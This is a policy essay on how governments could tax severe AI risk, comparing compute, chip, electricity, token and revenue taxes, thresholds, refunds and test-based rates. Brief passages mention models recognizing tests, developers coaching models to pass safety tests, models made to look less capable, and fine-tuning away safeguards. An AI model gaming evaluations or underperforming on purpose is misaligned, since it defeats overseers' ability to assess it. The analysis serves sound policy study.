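Experts can disagree when they assess a model's dangerous skills. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone develop a weapon, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it the lowest possible score. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the OpenAI statement that thezvi quotes.

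The expected loss from a catastrophe is even harder to estimate, because a long period without one still leaves its probability uncertain. If 1,000 models each operated for a year without a catastrophe, the yearly chance per model could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm from each model could range from almost nothing to $3 billion a year. Near misses could narrow that range, but only if someone could estimate how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

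## Which quantity to tax: training runs, all computation, chips, electricity or tokens

A tax on large training runs exempts most harmless computing, but developers can avoid much of the tax by making models more capable in other ways. A tax on all computation is harder to avoid, but hospitals and weather services would also pay it. Chips, electricity, tokens and data center receipts are easier for a tax office to count, but they are weaker indicators of the danger.

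| Tax base | Who can measure it | What it tracks best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers, with checks by cloud companies | Capability, among models built with similar methods | Capability gained outside the run |
| All AI computation | Cloud companies and data center owners | The total amount of AI activity | The difference between harmless and dangerous computing |
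| Chips | Chipmakers and importers | Capacity to compute | How much owners use the chips, and for what |
| Electricity | Utilities | Strain on the grid | What the machines are doing |
| Tokens sold | AI companies | Use of models that companies host | Training, and models that people run themselves |
| Data center receipts | Tax offices, from company accounts | The operator's sales | What customers do with the computing |

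### Training runs

Of these quantities, training compute is the most closely related to severe risk, because a large training run is usually what produces a new dangerous capability. But a developer can also train a smaller model and let it reason for longer each time someone uses it.

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. The model solved 75.7 percent of them, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much compute to answer. A tax on training would not have covered the extra compute that produced this improvement. A tax on pre-training alone would also miss the post-training that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, lets a developer skip nine-tenths of the pre-training.

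A simple model shows how a developer might respond to a tax on training compute. Suppose a system's capability depends on T × I, where T is training compute and I is the compute used to run the system. The cheapest way to reach a given capability is then to spend the same amount of money on each. If the tax doubles the price of training compute, the developer can keep capability the same at the lowest cost by cutting T by 29 percent and raising I by 41 percent. If T and I were equal at the start, total compute rises by 6 percent.

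The real exchange may be much less favorable, since o3 needed 172 times the compute to gain 12 points. How favorable it is also depends on how many people use the model. A company that answers billions of prompts a day has to pay for the extra reasoning every time, but someone planning an attack may need only one good answer.

### Learning from other models

A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers. Suppose the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one takes 10²⁴. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the large model's developer owes $100 million and the small model's developer owes $1 million, even if the small model learns the same dangerous skill.

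Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European Union does, narrows the gap only slightly. If the large model has 500 billion parameters, generating a trillion tokens of training data takes another 10²⁴ FLOP. This doubles the second developer's bill to $2 million, still a fiftieth of the first developer's. Most of the small model's advantage comes from the original training run, which the European method doesn't count again. A tax office could add that run to the small model's total, but if ten developers trained models on the same large model's output, the office would tax the original run eleven times.

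Adapting a published model raises a similar problem. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If someone removed the model's safeguards with 10²² FLOP of extra training, the modification would be far below the threshold, and the tax on it would be $10,000.

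Lowering the threshold would extend the tax to more ordinary businesses. Faivre and Cen point out that almost all companies that build products on other firms' models train those models further to suit their customers. A tax on every kind of training could push these companies to use unmodified models, even when further training would make a product safer.

Splitting a training run into pieces saves no tax if every FLOP is taxed at the same rate, but it can if small runs are exempt. With an exemption below 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ and sell the partly trained model to an affiliate, which would continue the training. The government could respond by adding up the compute used under each owner, if reliable records were passed on with the weights. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle and expect firms to restructure around them, perhaps by breaking up into several specialized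 companies.

### All computation

A tax on all AI computation closes many of these gaps. It covers training, synthetic data, failed experiments and long chains of reasoning, so a developer gains nothing by swapping one for another. But most of the computation it taxes is harmless, which is why the best flat rate in the earlier illustration achieved only 1 percent of the possible gain.

The government also has to decide which computing is AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine should count, since the results may later become training data. One bill in Congress on a tax break for data centers includes a test of whether a building is used "at least 20 percent" for developing or running AI, according to the Tax Foundation. An owner could stay below that threshold by moving some of the work elsewhere.

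Faivre and Cen consider a sales tax on the computing that data centers sell. It would apply to both training and inference, and because it would be a percentage of the price, the amount owed would adjust automatically as some kinds of computing became more valuable than others. But a company that builds its own data center would not owe the tax on computing it does there, because no sale takes place. They suggest taxing internal use as well, but think this would make sense only as a fixed charge per unit, because internal transfers have no market price.

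### Chips

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between taxing the stock of computing hardware and taxing the flow of its use. A tax on chips falls on the stock. Because few companies make advanced chips, officials could collect the tax at the factory or the border without inspecting data centers.

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a chip performs about 5 × 10²² FLOP in four years. To match a tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the government would have to charge about $50,000 for each chip.

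Once a company has paid a tax on a chip, doing more computation on that chip adds nothing to its bill. A developer that runs its chips day and night therefore pays less per FLOP than a hospital whose chips sit idle half the time. The tax also gives companies a reason to keep old chips longer and to buy faster ones. If a new chip does three times as much computing as an old one and is taxed the same amount, the tax per FLOP is a third as high. A tax on new purchases would miss the chips that companies already own. A yearly tax on every chip a company owns would cover those too, but officials would have to find them.

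According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026), 38 American states either exempt new data center equipment from sales tax or have no general sales tax. The group argues that servers, like metalworking machines, are production equipment and should be exempt from sales tax. This is the production-efficiency argument again, and it doesn't address harm to outsiders.

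### Electricity

Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for data center equipment and taxed the electricity instead (Holland & Knight, 2026), as Korinek and Lockwood's distinction suggests is possible. Data centers have owed 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour since July 1, 2026, and the tax runs for two years.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) is fairly simple to collect. The electricity supplier adds the tax to the data center's bill. Operators that generate their own power report how much they use, and state agencies verify it. The rate is the same whether a data center runs on coal or on its own wind or solar power. This surprised the law firm Greenberg Traurig, given that many people object to data centers over their effects on the grid and their fossil fuel emissions.

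The tax is tiny compared with the cost of frontier training. In a large cluster, H100 chips draw about 1.25 kilowatts each. At their rated speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours and use 35 million kilowatt-hours, on which the tax is about $380,000. Idle time and cooling might double the tax, but renting the chips costs about $70 million. To charge $100 million for the same run, Virginia would need a rate of nearly $3 a kilowatt-hour, which every data center that stores photographs or processes payroll would also have to pay.

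Virginia also caps its revenue from the tax at $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax reaches that cap when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If they used 80 billion, they would pay $880 million and get back $280 million, so the effective rate would fall to 0.75 cents. Above the cap, more computing adds nothing to the industry's total tax bill. That may suit a state that wants predictable revenue, but a tax meant to reflect harm would have to keep rising as the harm increased.

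A company can lower its electricity tax by buying chips that do more computing per kilowatt-hour. This helps the grid, but it makes the tax a weaker stand-in for severe risk, because the tax on a given training run falls as hardware improves as well as when training methods improve.

### Tokens

A token tax falls on the use of finished models. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to what AI companies charge for tokens. If the rate is 10 percent and a customer buys $1 of tokens, the company pays the government 10 cents. The money goes to the country where the customer is, so a company can't avoid the tax by moving its data center.

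Tokens are a reasonable measure of how much people use a company's models, which matters for job loss and some kinds of misuse. But a token tax has large gaps for severe risk, because it doesn't apply to training or to models that a company uses only internally. It also misses anyone who downloads a published model and runs it on their own chips, since they buy no tokens. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses that use AI as an input, for the same efficiency reasons as Korinek and Lockwood.

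Irwin and colleagues treat this last gap as a research problem. They suggest tracking advanced chips and building ways to verify what the chips are doing. If that worked, however, the government would already have much of what it needs to tax computation directly.

Hosted models are difficult to audit too. A company could charge its customers for one number of tokens and report a smaller number to the government. It could also secretly use a cheaper model, and customers can't see many of the reasoning tokens. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts from outside, and to fall back on a standard charge for each type of model when they can't. If that fails, auditors would look inside the model. Nobody has yet solved how to do the first two, so a government that started today would need the third, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets.

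Irwin and colleagues also set out the case for a FLOP tax. It may be easier to audit, and lawmakers already use FLOP thresholds as a proxy for capability and risk. Irwin and colleagues' main objection is that FLOP are an unstable measure of the work AI replaces. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then halves the FLOP needed to produce the same tokens. The FLOP tax owed on that code falls by half, although the model still replaces the same amount of human work. They say that a token tax would stay the same.

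Irwin and colleagues propose taxing a percentage of the price of tokens, rather than a fixed amount per token. If a developer passes on its savings by halving the price, the tax per token also halves. A fixed charge would avoid this, but companies could reduce what they owe by fitting more text into each token. Neither tax depends on whether 1,000 tokens contain code for a website or code for attacking a power grid. Irwin and colleagues would allow different rates for different families of models, and would welcome combining token and FLOP taxes.

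### Data center receipts

The leading federal proposals use money as the tax base. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wants an excise tax on data center operators' revenue. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published in August, describes a "low single-digit rate". The later draft bill leaves the rate open but would make it higher for data centers that serve the largest cloud companies, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposes a rate of 10 percent.

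If a developer rents chips for $70 million to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, Gallego's tax on the rental revenue would be $7 million, and Wyden's, at 3 percent, would be $2.1 million. A drug company that spent $70 million on computing at the same data center would generate the same tax.

Wyden's staff propose a different solution from Faivre and Cen's for companies that use their own data centers. They would tax either actual receipts or the data center's costs plus a profit margin, whichever is greater. Suppose a company counts $200 million a year for its buildings and equipment and spends $150 million on wages, electricity and other expenses. With a 20 percent margin (the staff don't give a figure), costs plus margin would come to $420 million. If its books showed only $100 million in receipts, the company would still pay tax on $420 million.

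The minimum would apply to operators with very large holdings, for example more than $25 billion in data center assets. It would also apply where a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services uses more than half of a data center. The second rule would give big customers a reason to spread their work across several data centers and use no more than half of each.

The staff would also reduce the tax for all but the largest companies, in proportion to the share of a data center's assets that dates from before 2024. If that share is a fifth, the tax falls by 20 percent. This makes sense for a tax aimed at the recent building boom but not for one aimed at AI risk, because a dangerous training run is no safer on older machines.

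A company owes a tax on receipts even if it makes little or no profit. A data center that takes in $100 million and spends $97 million would lose its whole profit to a 3 percent tax, before paying any other tax. Michel (2026) warns in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* that some data centers could owe more in tax than they make in profit.

For dangerous large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits. They acknowledge that this tax wouldn't distinguish good uses from bad or put a price on any particular harm. It would also collect nothing from a company that lost money while giving its model weights away.

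### Moving the computing elsewhere

A training run produces a file of weights, so a developer can rent chips in another country, train a model there and send the file home over the internet. If the government taxes only computing within its borders, the developer owes no tax on that run.

The earlier rule for taxing coal but not peat can be used to estimate how much the best tax at home falls when computation moves abroad. If six of every ten FLOP the tax removes at home reappear abroad and are just as harmful, the best tax at home is 40 percent of the harm per FLOP. If all ten reappear, the best tax is zero.

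Nobody has measured that ratio for AI training, and the evidence on data centers is indirect. A report by the State of Georgia assumes that 70 percent of data center activity would have come to the state without its tax break, but that figure concerns where companies put buildings, not where they train models. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that the industry used to defend its tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to leave. By 2026, other states were considering their own restrictions, and Virginia's Senate Democrats bet that the threat was no longer credible. Their tax is too new and too small to show whether a much larger one would drive training away.

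Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers. They note that non-tax barriers and America's lead in advanced data centers may discourage companies from moving abroad. They are firmer about data centers in space, and would withhold tax from American customers' payments to those centers.

In November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad, but he gave no details and had not yet told his officials, according to the Associated Press article *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Such a tax could keep American developers at home, but it wouldn't apply to foreign ones.

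Faivre and Cen recommend that governments adopt similar taxes together, or tax what customers buy, because companies can relocate machines more easily than customers. A government could charge for a model's training when the model goes on sale in its market, wherever the training took place. That would cover a foreign company's commercial model, but not a model that is stolen, published for free, or kept inside the company.

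### What lawmakers want from these taxes

Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, mentioned environmental and community impact in her statement on the state's tax, according to News From The States. The money goes into the state's general fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants to tax the energy that data centers use. She hopes to offset higher utility bills and share the gains from AI more widely, Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*.

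Wyden's staff give energy prices, pressure on local resources and upheaval at work as the reasons for his tax. They say his priority for the money is to help people whom AI harms economically. Gallego would spend the revenue from his tax on a federal public works program to prevent mass unemployment, according to *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026) ("Arizona senator promises a tax on robots, data centers and AI"). He would also tax robots and consider a tax on tokens.

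Representative Greg Casar has introduced a bill to tax tokens and create a Work Protection Administration, according to its official title published by the U.S. Congress. PolicyRisk puts the starting rates at about 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for transactions, and both would rise if unemployment rose. The tax could therefore increase in a recession even if AI models were becoming safer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also proposed a tax in response to unemployment, set at 3 percent of revenue from the use of models, according to Fortune (2026).

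Some of these plans may well pass in some form. Wyden will chair the Finance Committee in 2027, and he released his draft with the Senate's Democratic leader. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) argues that removing existing tax breaks would be easier than enacting the new excise tax, because several Republicans have made similar proposals.

None of these taxes prices severe AI risk, because their rates don't depend on what a model can do, who can use it or how well its safeguards work. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel list global security among the worries behind AI tax proposals, but complain that lawmakers have started choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package deals with taxes and AI risk separately. One proposal would change how data centers are taxed, and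 another would require developers to provide access to frontier models before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

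## Setting the rate so that it follows the harm

A government could keep compute as the tax base but tie the rate to something closer to the harm. It could charge larger runs more per FLOP, revise the rate as methods improve, refund part of the tax to developers who make their models safer, or set the rate after testing each model. Refunds and tests can match the charge to the harm most closely, but they rely on information about risk, so the tax depends less on compute.

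### Higher rates for larger runs

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger thezvi calls for a "super-linear" tax on training, which would rise more than proportionally with a model's size, compute and data. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who had proposed a small tax on each call a program makes to a language model, to discourage people from leaving models running in loops. thezvi objects that this tax would fall mostly on cheap, useful calls and would push developers to train the most powerful model they could, so that each call was worth the tax. He argues that a tax on training would instead push them toward smaller models. He also thinks it would be easier to enforce, because officials could check whether anyone had paid the tax on any model in use.

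A simple schedule of this kind is

T = T₀ × (C/C₀)^p,

where C is training compute, T₀ is the tax on a run of size C₀, and p is greater than 1. If p is 2 and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP owes $1 million, a run of 10²⁶ owes $100 million and a run of 10²⁷ owes $10 billion. The rate per 10¹⁸ FLOP goes from 10 cents to $1 to $10.

That schedule is right if harm increases a hundredfold when compute increases tenfold. In the two invented patterns described earlier, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP multiplied the harm by 1,000 when danger came late and by 1.1 when it came early. The right p would be 3 in the first case and less than 0.05 in the second, and nobody knows whether either pattern is close to the truth.

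A steep schedule also weakens faster as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a $100 million tax on that capability drops after three years to about $137,000 with p = 2, compared with $3.7 million at a flat rate.

Sammet and Wale, in *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prefer a flat rate for this reason. They imagine a $1 trillion tax on a model with just enough parameters to match human abilities in general. If somebody finds a way to do it with half the parameters, a proportional tax is still $500 billion, which nobody could afford. A tax that rises exponentially might shrink by a factor of a million. Their formula for the fee on a model is

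fee = γ × P × D − K, or zero if that is negative,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of bytes of training data, γ is a constant and K is an allowance that exempts small models. Anyone who trains an existing model further pays the difference between the fees for the finished model and the starting one, so doing a run in stages saves nothing.

They calculate γ by assuming that ChatGPT should owe $1 billion. If ChatGPT has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 45 terabytes of text, γ is about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. A small skin cancer detection model with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would then owe 73 cents, even with no allowance.

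A tax on P × D is closer to a flat FLOP tax than it looks. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (P) times the number of tokens, and a token of English text takes up about four bytes, so P × D is nearly proportional to compute when D is measured in bytes. The tax on the cancer model is 73 cents because the model is tiny, while the tax on a harmless language model the size of ChatGPT would be $1 billion.

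Bytes are also harder to count than FLOP. Faivre and Cen estimate that GPT-3, which has the 175 billion parameters in this example, was trained on about 240 billion unique tokens, or roughly one terabyte. With that figure, the tax would be about $21 million instead of $1 billion. A tax office would need rules for text that a developer collects and then discards, text that is used twice in training, and text that a model generates for its own post-training.

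### Bunching below a threshold

Sammet and Wale also consider sparing small developers by exempting models below a certain number of parameters. Developers of larger models would pay the full rate on every parameter. If the threshold were 100 billion parameters, a developer using 45 terabytes of text would owe $571 million for exceeding it by one parameter.

Developers will tend to stop just short of a jump like that, which economists call bunching. Suppose each doubling of training compute is worth the same amount to a developer, computing costs 70 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and runs below 10²⁶ FLOP are exempt. Above that line, the government could charge $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP on the whole run, or only on the part beyond 10²⁶. The developer would then choose these sizes:

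| Run planned without a tax | If the tax covers the whole run | If the tax covers only the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Just under 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Just under 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |

When the tax covers the whole run, developers who had planned to use between 10²⁶ and about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP all stop just under the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and nobody does a run between the threshold and about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Taxing only the compute above the threshold removes that gap, but developers who had planned to use up to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP still stop at the threshold.

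Some of this reduction is useful because a smaller run usually produces a weaker model. But a developer who stops at the threshold can try to make up the lost capability with uncounted post-training or longer reasoning, which would make its model more dangerous than expected from its counted compute. A smoothly rising rate avoids having a threshold, though someone still has to choose how fast the rate rises.

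### Revising the rate

Sammet and Wale say somebody should keep adjusting γ and the allowance. They doubt every country would do this honestly, so they suggest an international body, perhaps under the United Nations, similar to the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. They don't say what evidence the new body would use.

One option is to hold steady the charge on a capability instead of the charge per FLOP. Evaluators could choose a set of dangerous tasks and look for the smallest training run, C_min, that has produced a model able to do them. If G is the intended charge, the rate is

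r = G/C_min.

With G at $100 million, the rate rises from $1 to $3 per 10¹⁸ FLOP when the smallest run shrinks from 10²⁶ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The evaluators would need legal power to demand compute figures that companies now keep private. Developers would also have a reason to hide efficient methods, because reporting one would raise everyone's rate, including their own.

Delay matters a great deal. Suppose the evidence is L years old when a new rate takes effect, the rate then stays fixed for S years, and efficiency improves g-fold a year. The charge on the capability starts at G/g^L and falls to G/g^(L+S) before the next revision. If G is $100 million:

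| Revision schedule | Threefold annual progress | Sixfold annual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months, on 3-month-old evidence | $76 million, falling to $58 million | $64 million, falling to $41 million |
| Every year, on 6-month-old evidence | $58 million, falling to $19 million | $41 million, falling to $7 million |
| Every 2 years, on year-old evidence | $33 million, falling to $4 million | $17 million, falling to $0.5 million |

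A legislature would struggle to match even the slowest of these schedules. An expert agency could move faster, but politicians can still overrule it, as the swings in America's official cost of carbon show. Companies will also lobby the agency. Faivre and Cen point out that AI firms have plenty of money and technical skill, while the people an AI tax is supposed to help are scattered. They also cite evidence that companies that lobby pay lower effective tax rates.

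The government could also schedule increases in advance and use revisions only to correct the forecast. If the rate automatically rises threefold a year and efficiency improves sixfold, annual revisions based on six-month-old evidence keep the charge above $35 million. Without the scheduled increases, the same revisions would let it fall to $7 million. But developers who know the rate is going up will hurry to finish runs before it does. If it rises from $1 to $3 per 10¹⁸ FLOP every January, finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in December saves $200 million. With monthly increases of about 10 percent, finishing a month early saves only about $10 million.

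A comment under *Data Taxation* suggests a threshold that moves with the leading model. A new model with at least 30 percent as many parameters as the leading one would pay a levy in proportion to how far it exceeded that threshold. Nobody would have to estimate efficiency. But if the levy used compute instead of parameters, and the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, a copy of this year's leading model would be exempt next year, because it would use only 20 percent as much compute as the new leader. That is fine if the danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, but the levy would exempt the groups it should charge if the danger comes from more and more of them acquiring an existing capability.

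### A tax with a refund

Many shops charge a deposit on a bottle and refund it when the customer returns the bottle. Anyone who throws the bottle in a river loses the deposit, so nobody has to watch for dumping. *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011), from Resources for the Future, lists similar schemes for car batteries, motor oil and tires.

The same approach can work for pollution that is too hard to measure. Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, treat emissions as an input, because a mill that can emit more soot can make more cloth with the same labor. Let q_d be the extra cloth from emitting one more kilogram of soot, and q_c the extra cloth from one more hour of labor. If a kilogram of soot does t dollars of damage, the government should

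- tax each bolt of cloth at t/q_d, and
- subsidize each hour of labor at t × q_c/q_d.

Suppose t is $3, another kilogram of soot yields half a bolt, and another hour of labor yields a quarter of a bolt. The tax is then $6 a bolt and the subsidy is $1.50 an hour. If the mill adds an hour of labor, it pays $1.50 more tax on the extra cloth and gets $1.50 back. If it emits another kilogram of soot, it pays $3 more tax and gets no subsidy. The mill faces the same incentives as under a $3 soot tax, even though nobody has measured the soot.

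The subsidy leads the mill to use cleaner methods. On its own, it would also make cloth cheaper, so people would buy more. The tax on cloth prevents that. Fullerton and Wolverton show that the government keeps exactly as much money as a tax on emissions would have raised. The government can also tax a dirty input instead of the product, as it did when the mill paid $30 for each tonne of coal and received $120 for each filter bag.

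In *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*, Fullerton and Wolverton (1997) argue that a tax combined with a subsidy may be easier to enforce and enact than a tax on emissions. They call the tax part a presumptive tax because the government presumes that everyone uses dirty technology and pays back those who don't. For AI, the government could presume that every large training run produces a dangerous model with no safeguards unless the developer shows otherwise.

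Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would do $500 million of expected harm without precautions. The deposit is then $5 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, or $500 million in all. The developer can take three precautions, and the government refunds the harm that each one avoids:

| Precaution | Cost to the developer | Harm avoided and refund |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights against theft | $40 million | $200 million |
| Blocking dangerous requests | $30 million | $150 million |
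| Adding a second monitoring system | $60 million | $50 million |

The developer protects the weights and blocks dangerous requests, but skips the second monitoring system because it costs more than the refund it would earn. The developer gets back $350 million and pays a net tax of $150 million, which equals the remaining harm. Under a plain compute tax, its bill would not depend on the precautions it took.

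Refunds without the tax would be dangerous because the developer would receive $280 million more than its two precautions cost. A developer whose model would otherwise lose $100 million could then make $180 million by training it, and the public would bear $150 million of harm from a model that nobody would have built without the subsidy.

Unlike an ordinary training tax, a refund can also influence what happens after training. In the earlier example, a developer stood to earn $300 million by releasing a model that would do $500 million of harm. It would do better to keep the model locked up if that got it $450 million of its deposit back. Harmless users can reclaim their deposits too. A hospital that uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model to read scans would deposit $5 million and recover it by showing that the model does nothing else. It would still have to raise the $5 million up front and pay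 for an audit, so a sensible scheme would exempt runs whose deposit is smaller than the cost of an audit.

The refunds are hard to set correctly. If two precautions would each halve the harm on their own, together they leave a quarter of it. Refunding $250 million for each precaution would return the whole $500 million deposit, even though the model would still cause $125 million of harm.

Better training methods cause a larger problem. If the same model takes a fifth of the compute, its deposit falls to $100 million while the refunds stay at $350 million, so the government pays the developer a net $250 million to train a model that still does $150 million of harm. Capping refunds at the deposit would prevent this. But if the compute needed fell to a third each year, the deposit would drop from $500 million to under $19 million in three years, too little to pay for either of the worthwhile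 precautions. A refund scheme therefore needs its deposit rate revised as often as any other compute tax.

Someone also has to check the precautions. Fullerton and Wolverton admit that officials may struggle to identify every clean input, and that a generous refund for recycling could lead people to steal other people's waste. A developer could similarly claim a refund for a safeguard that barely works. Paying the $350 million refund in five yearly installments and stopping if the weights leak would help. An industry with several pollutants is even harder to tax this way, because the government has to charge everyone for the worst one and give partial refunds for the others. An AI scheme would need separate refunds for biological misuse, hacking and loss of control.

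Work on cars suggests that a standard list of refunds would fall short of an ideal tax. In *Can Taxes on Cars and on Gasoline Mimic an Unavailable Tax*, Fullerton and West (2002) show that when drivers are identical, a gasoline tax, an engine-size tax and a subsidy for pollution-control equipment can together match a tax on emissions. When drivers differ, this works only if each driver's gasoline tax depends on the car. In their later paper, they estimate that uniform taxes on gasoline, engine size and vehicle age achieve 71 percent of the gain from an ideal tax, compared with 62 percent for a gasoline tax alone. Knittel and Sandler, using different data and a different model, estimated 30 percent for gasoline alone. Like drivers, AI developers differ. A safeguard may prevent far more harm on one AI model than on another, so a single refund for it would be too high for some developers and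 too low for others.

### Rates based on tests

A more direct approach is to test each model and multiply its tax by a factor m that depends on the result:

tax = r × m × C.

Christoph's risk-weighted permits work this way. Faivre and Cen discuss exempting firms or lowering their tax if their systems do well on benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy. They warn that firms may pass the formal test "while changing little about underlying risk", so officials would have to choose the benchmarks carefully, keep updating them and watch for gaming.

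A tax discount for passing a safety test would make gaming the test attractive. Suppose the rate is $5 per 10¹⁸ FLOP and a model that passes pays a fifth of the usual tax. Passing would then save $400 million on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If making the model safer costs $150 million and coaching it to pass costs $10 million, a developer that cares only about profit will coach it. The expected fine for coaching must exceed $140 million to make the safer model the cheaper choice. If inspectors catch one cheat in five, the fine itself must exceed $700 million.

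A sliding scale would reduce the pressure around the pass mark. If the same $400 million discount were spread over 100 points, each point would be worth $4 million. Secret tests run by outsiders would help too. But a developer can also lower its tax by making a model look less capable than it is, and an evaluator may not be able to tell such a model from one that is actually weak.

Even a mediocre test could improve the tax a lot. In the earlier illustration of frontier models with very different safeguards, a flat rate achieved 28 percent of the ideal gain. By the regression formula, a test that explained a quarter of the variation in harm would raise that to 46 percent, and one that explained half would raise it to 64 percent. These figures assume that the test stays as accurate once hundreds of millions of developers' dollars depend on its results, which is doubtful.

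### Why not charge for the risk itself?

If evaluators can work out the right multiplier, they don't need compute. Let H be the expected harm from a model. The correct multiplier is m = H/(r × C), and putting this into the formula gives

tax = r × [H/(r × C)] × C = H.

If a multiplier adjusts the tax on each model to equal its expected harm, the amount of compute used no longer affects the tax. Suppose the base rate is $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and two models each do $500 million of expected harm. If one developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP and the other uses 10²⁵, the correct multipliers are 5 and 50, and both developers pay $500 million. The government could charge that amount without measuring compute, or it could require the developers to make the models safer.

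Compute is still useful for estimating harm while tests are unreliable. If the estimate is $300 million from compute and $100 million from a test, and the two methods' past errors have been equally large and unrelated, the average of $200 million is a better guess than either. Compute should count for less as the tests improve. Compute can also help catch cheating on the tests. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP scores no better than one trained with 10²⁴, somebody should find out why.

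Defenders of a compute tax can reply that measuring risk is expensive. Counting compute is much cheaper, and the study of the River Kennet found that low running costs can make an input tax the better choice. *Token Taxes* argues that governments could enforce a charge on inference through existing systems for governing compute, and these systems would be at least as useful for tracking large training runs. But a regulator who uses compute to decide which models to test would benefit just as much from the low cost of counting it.

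The case for collecting early is better. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, so a government can demand a deposit before the run starts. If it waits until harm occurs, it may be too late to collect. Liability law, which one commenter under thezvi's post prefers, makes developers pay for the damage they cause, but they can't lose more than they are worth. If a developer worth $2 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $20 million.

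Payment has to come before the computing happens. thezvi points out that tax authorities work far more slowly than AI threats may develop, and a bill that arrives the following April would come too late to stop the run. A cloud company could collect the deposit before it gives a customer access to the chips. A government could also act early without a tax, by requiring insurance or strict security before a large run begins.

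The small number of large developers is mostly a reason to regulate them directly. The commenter on *Data Taxation* who suggests a moving threshold also argues that Pigouvian taxes suit problems with billions of separate polluters, whereas probably fewer than five firms at a time have a realistic chance of building AI with human-level general ability. The commenter would require those firms to get permission from an international body before training anything beyond a certain level. A carbon tax is valuable partly because no official could learn the cheapest way for every household and factory to cut emissions, but officials can learn a great deal about five companies. Having so few developers would also help a well-designed tax by making refunds easier to check, but it removes much of the reason for preferring a tax. The number of large models may not stay small, since forecasters expect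 dozens above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028.

A tax has one political advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen note that the Senate can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

### Using compute only to decide what to test

Suppose 20 developers each plan a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and each must either go ahead or cancel. One model would do $2 billion of harm and earn its developer $500 million. The other 19 would do no harm, and 14 of these would earn $250 million each and five would earn $60 million each.

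The average harm is $100 million a run, so a flat tax set to match it is $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and each developer owes $100 million. The five least profitable harmless projects shut down, which wastes $300 million. The dangerous project pays the tax and goes ahead, so the tax prevents no harm.

Suppose the government tests all 20 models for $2 million each and blocks any that fail before they can do damage. The tests catch the dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly fail each harmless one 5 percent of the time. On average, blocking the dangerous model gains $1.35 billion after subtracting its developer's lost profit, wrongly blocking harmless models costs $190 million, and the tests cost $40 million. The net gain is $1.12 billion. It would still be slightly positive if the tests caught the dangerous model only one time in six.

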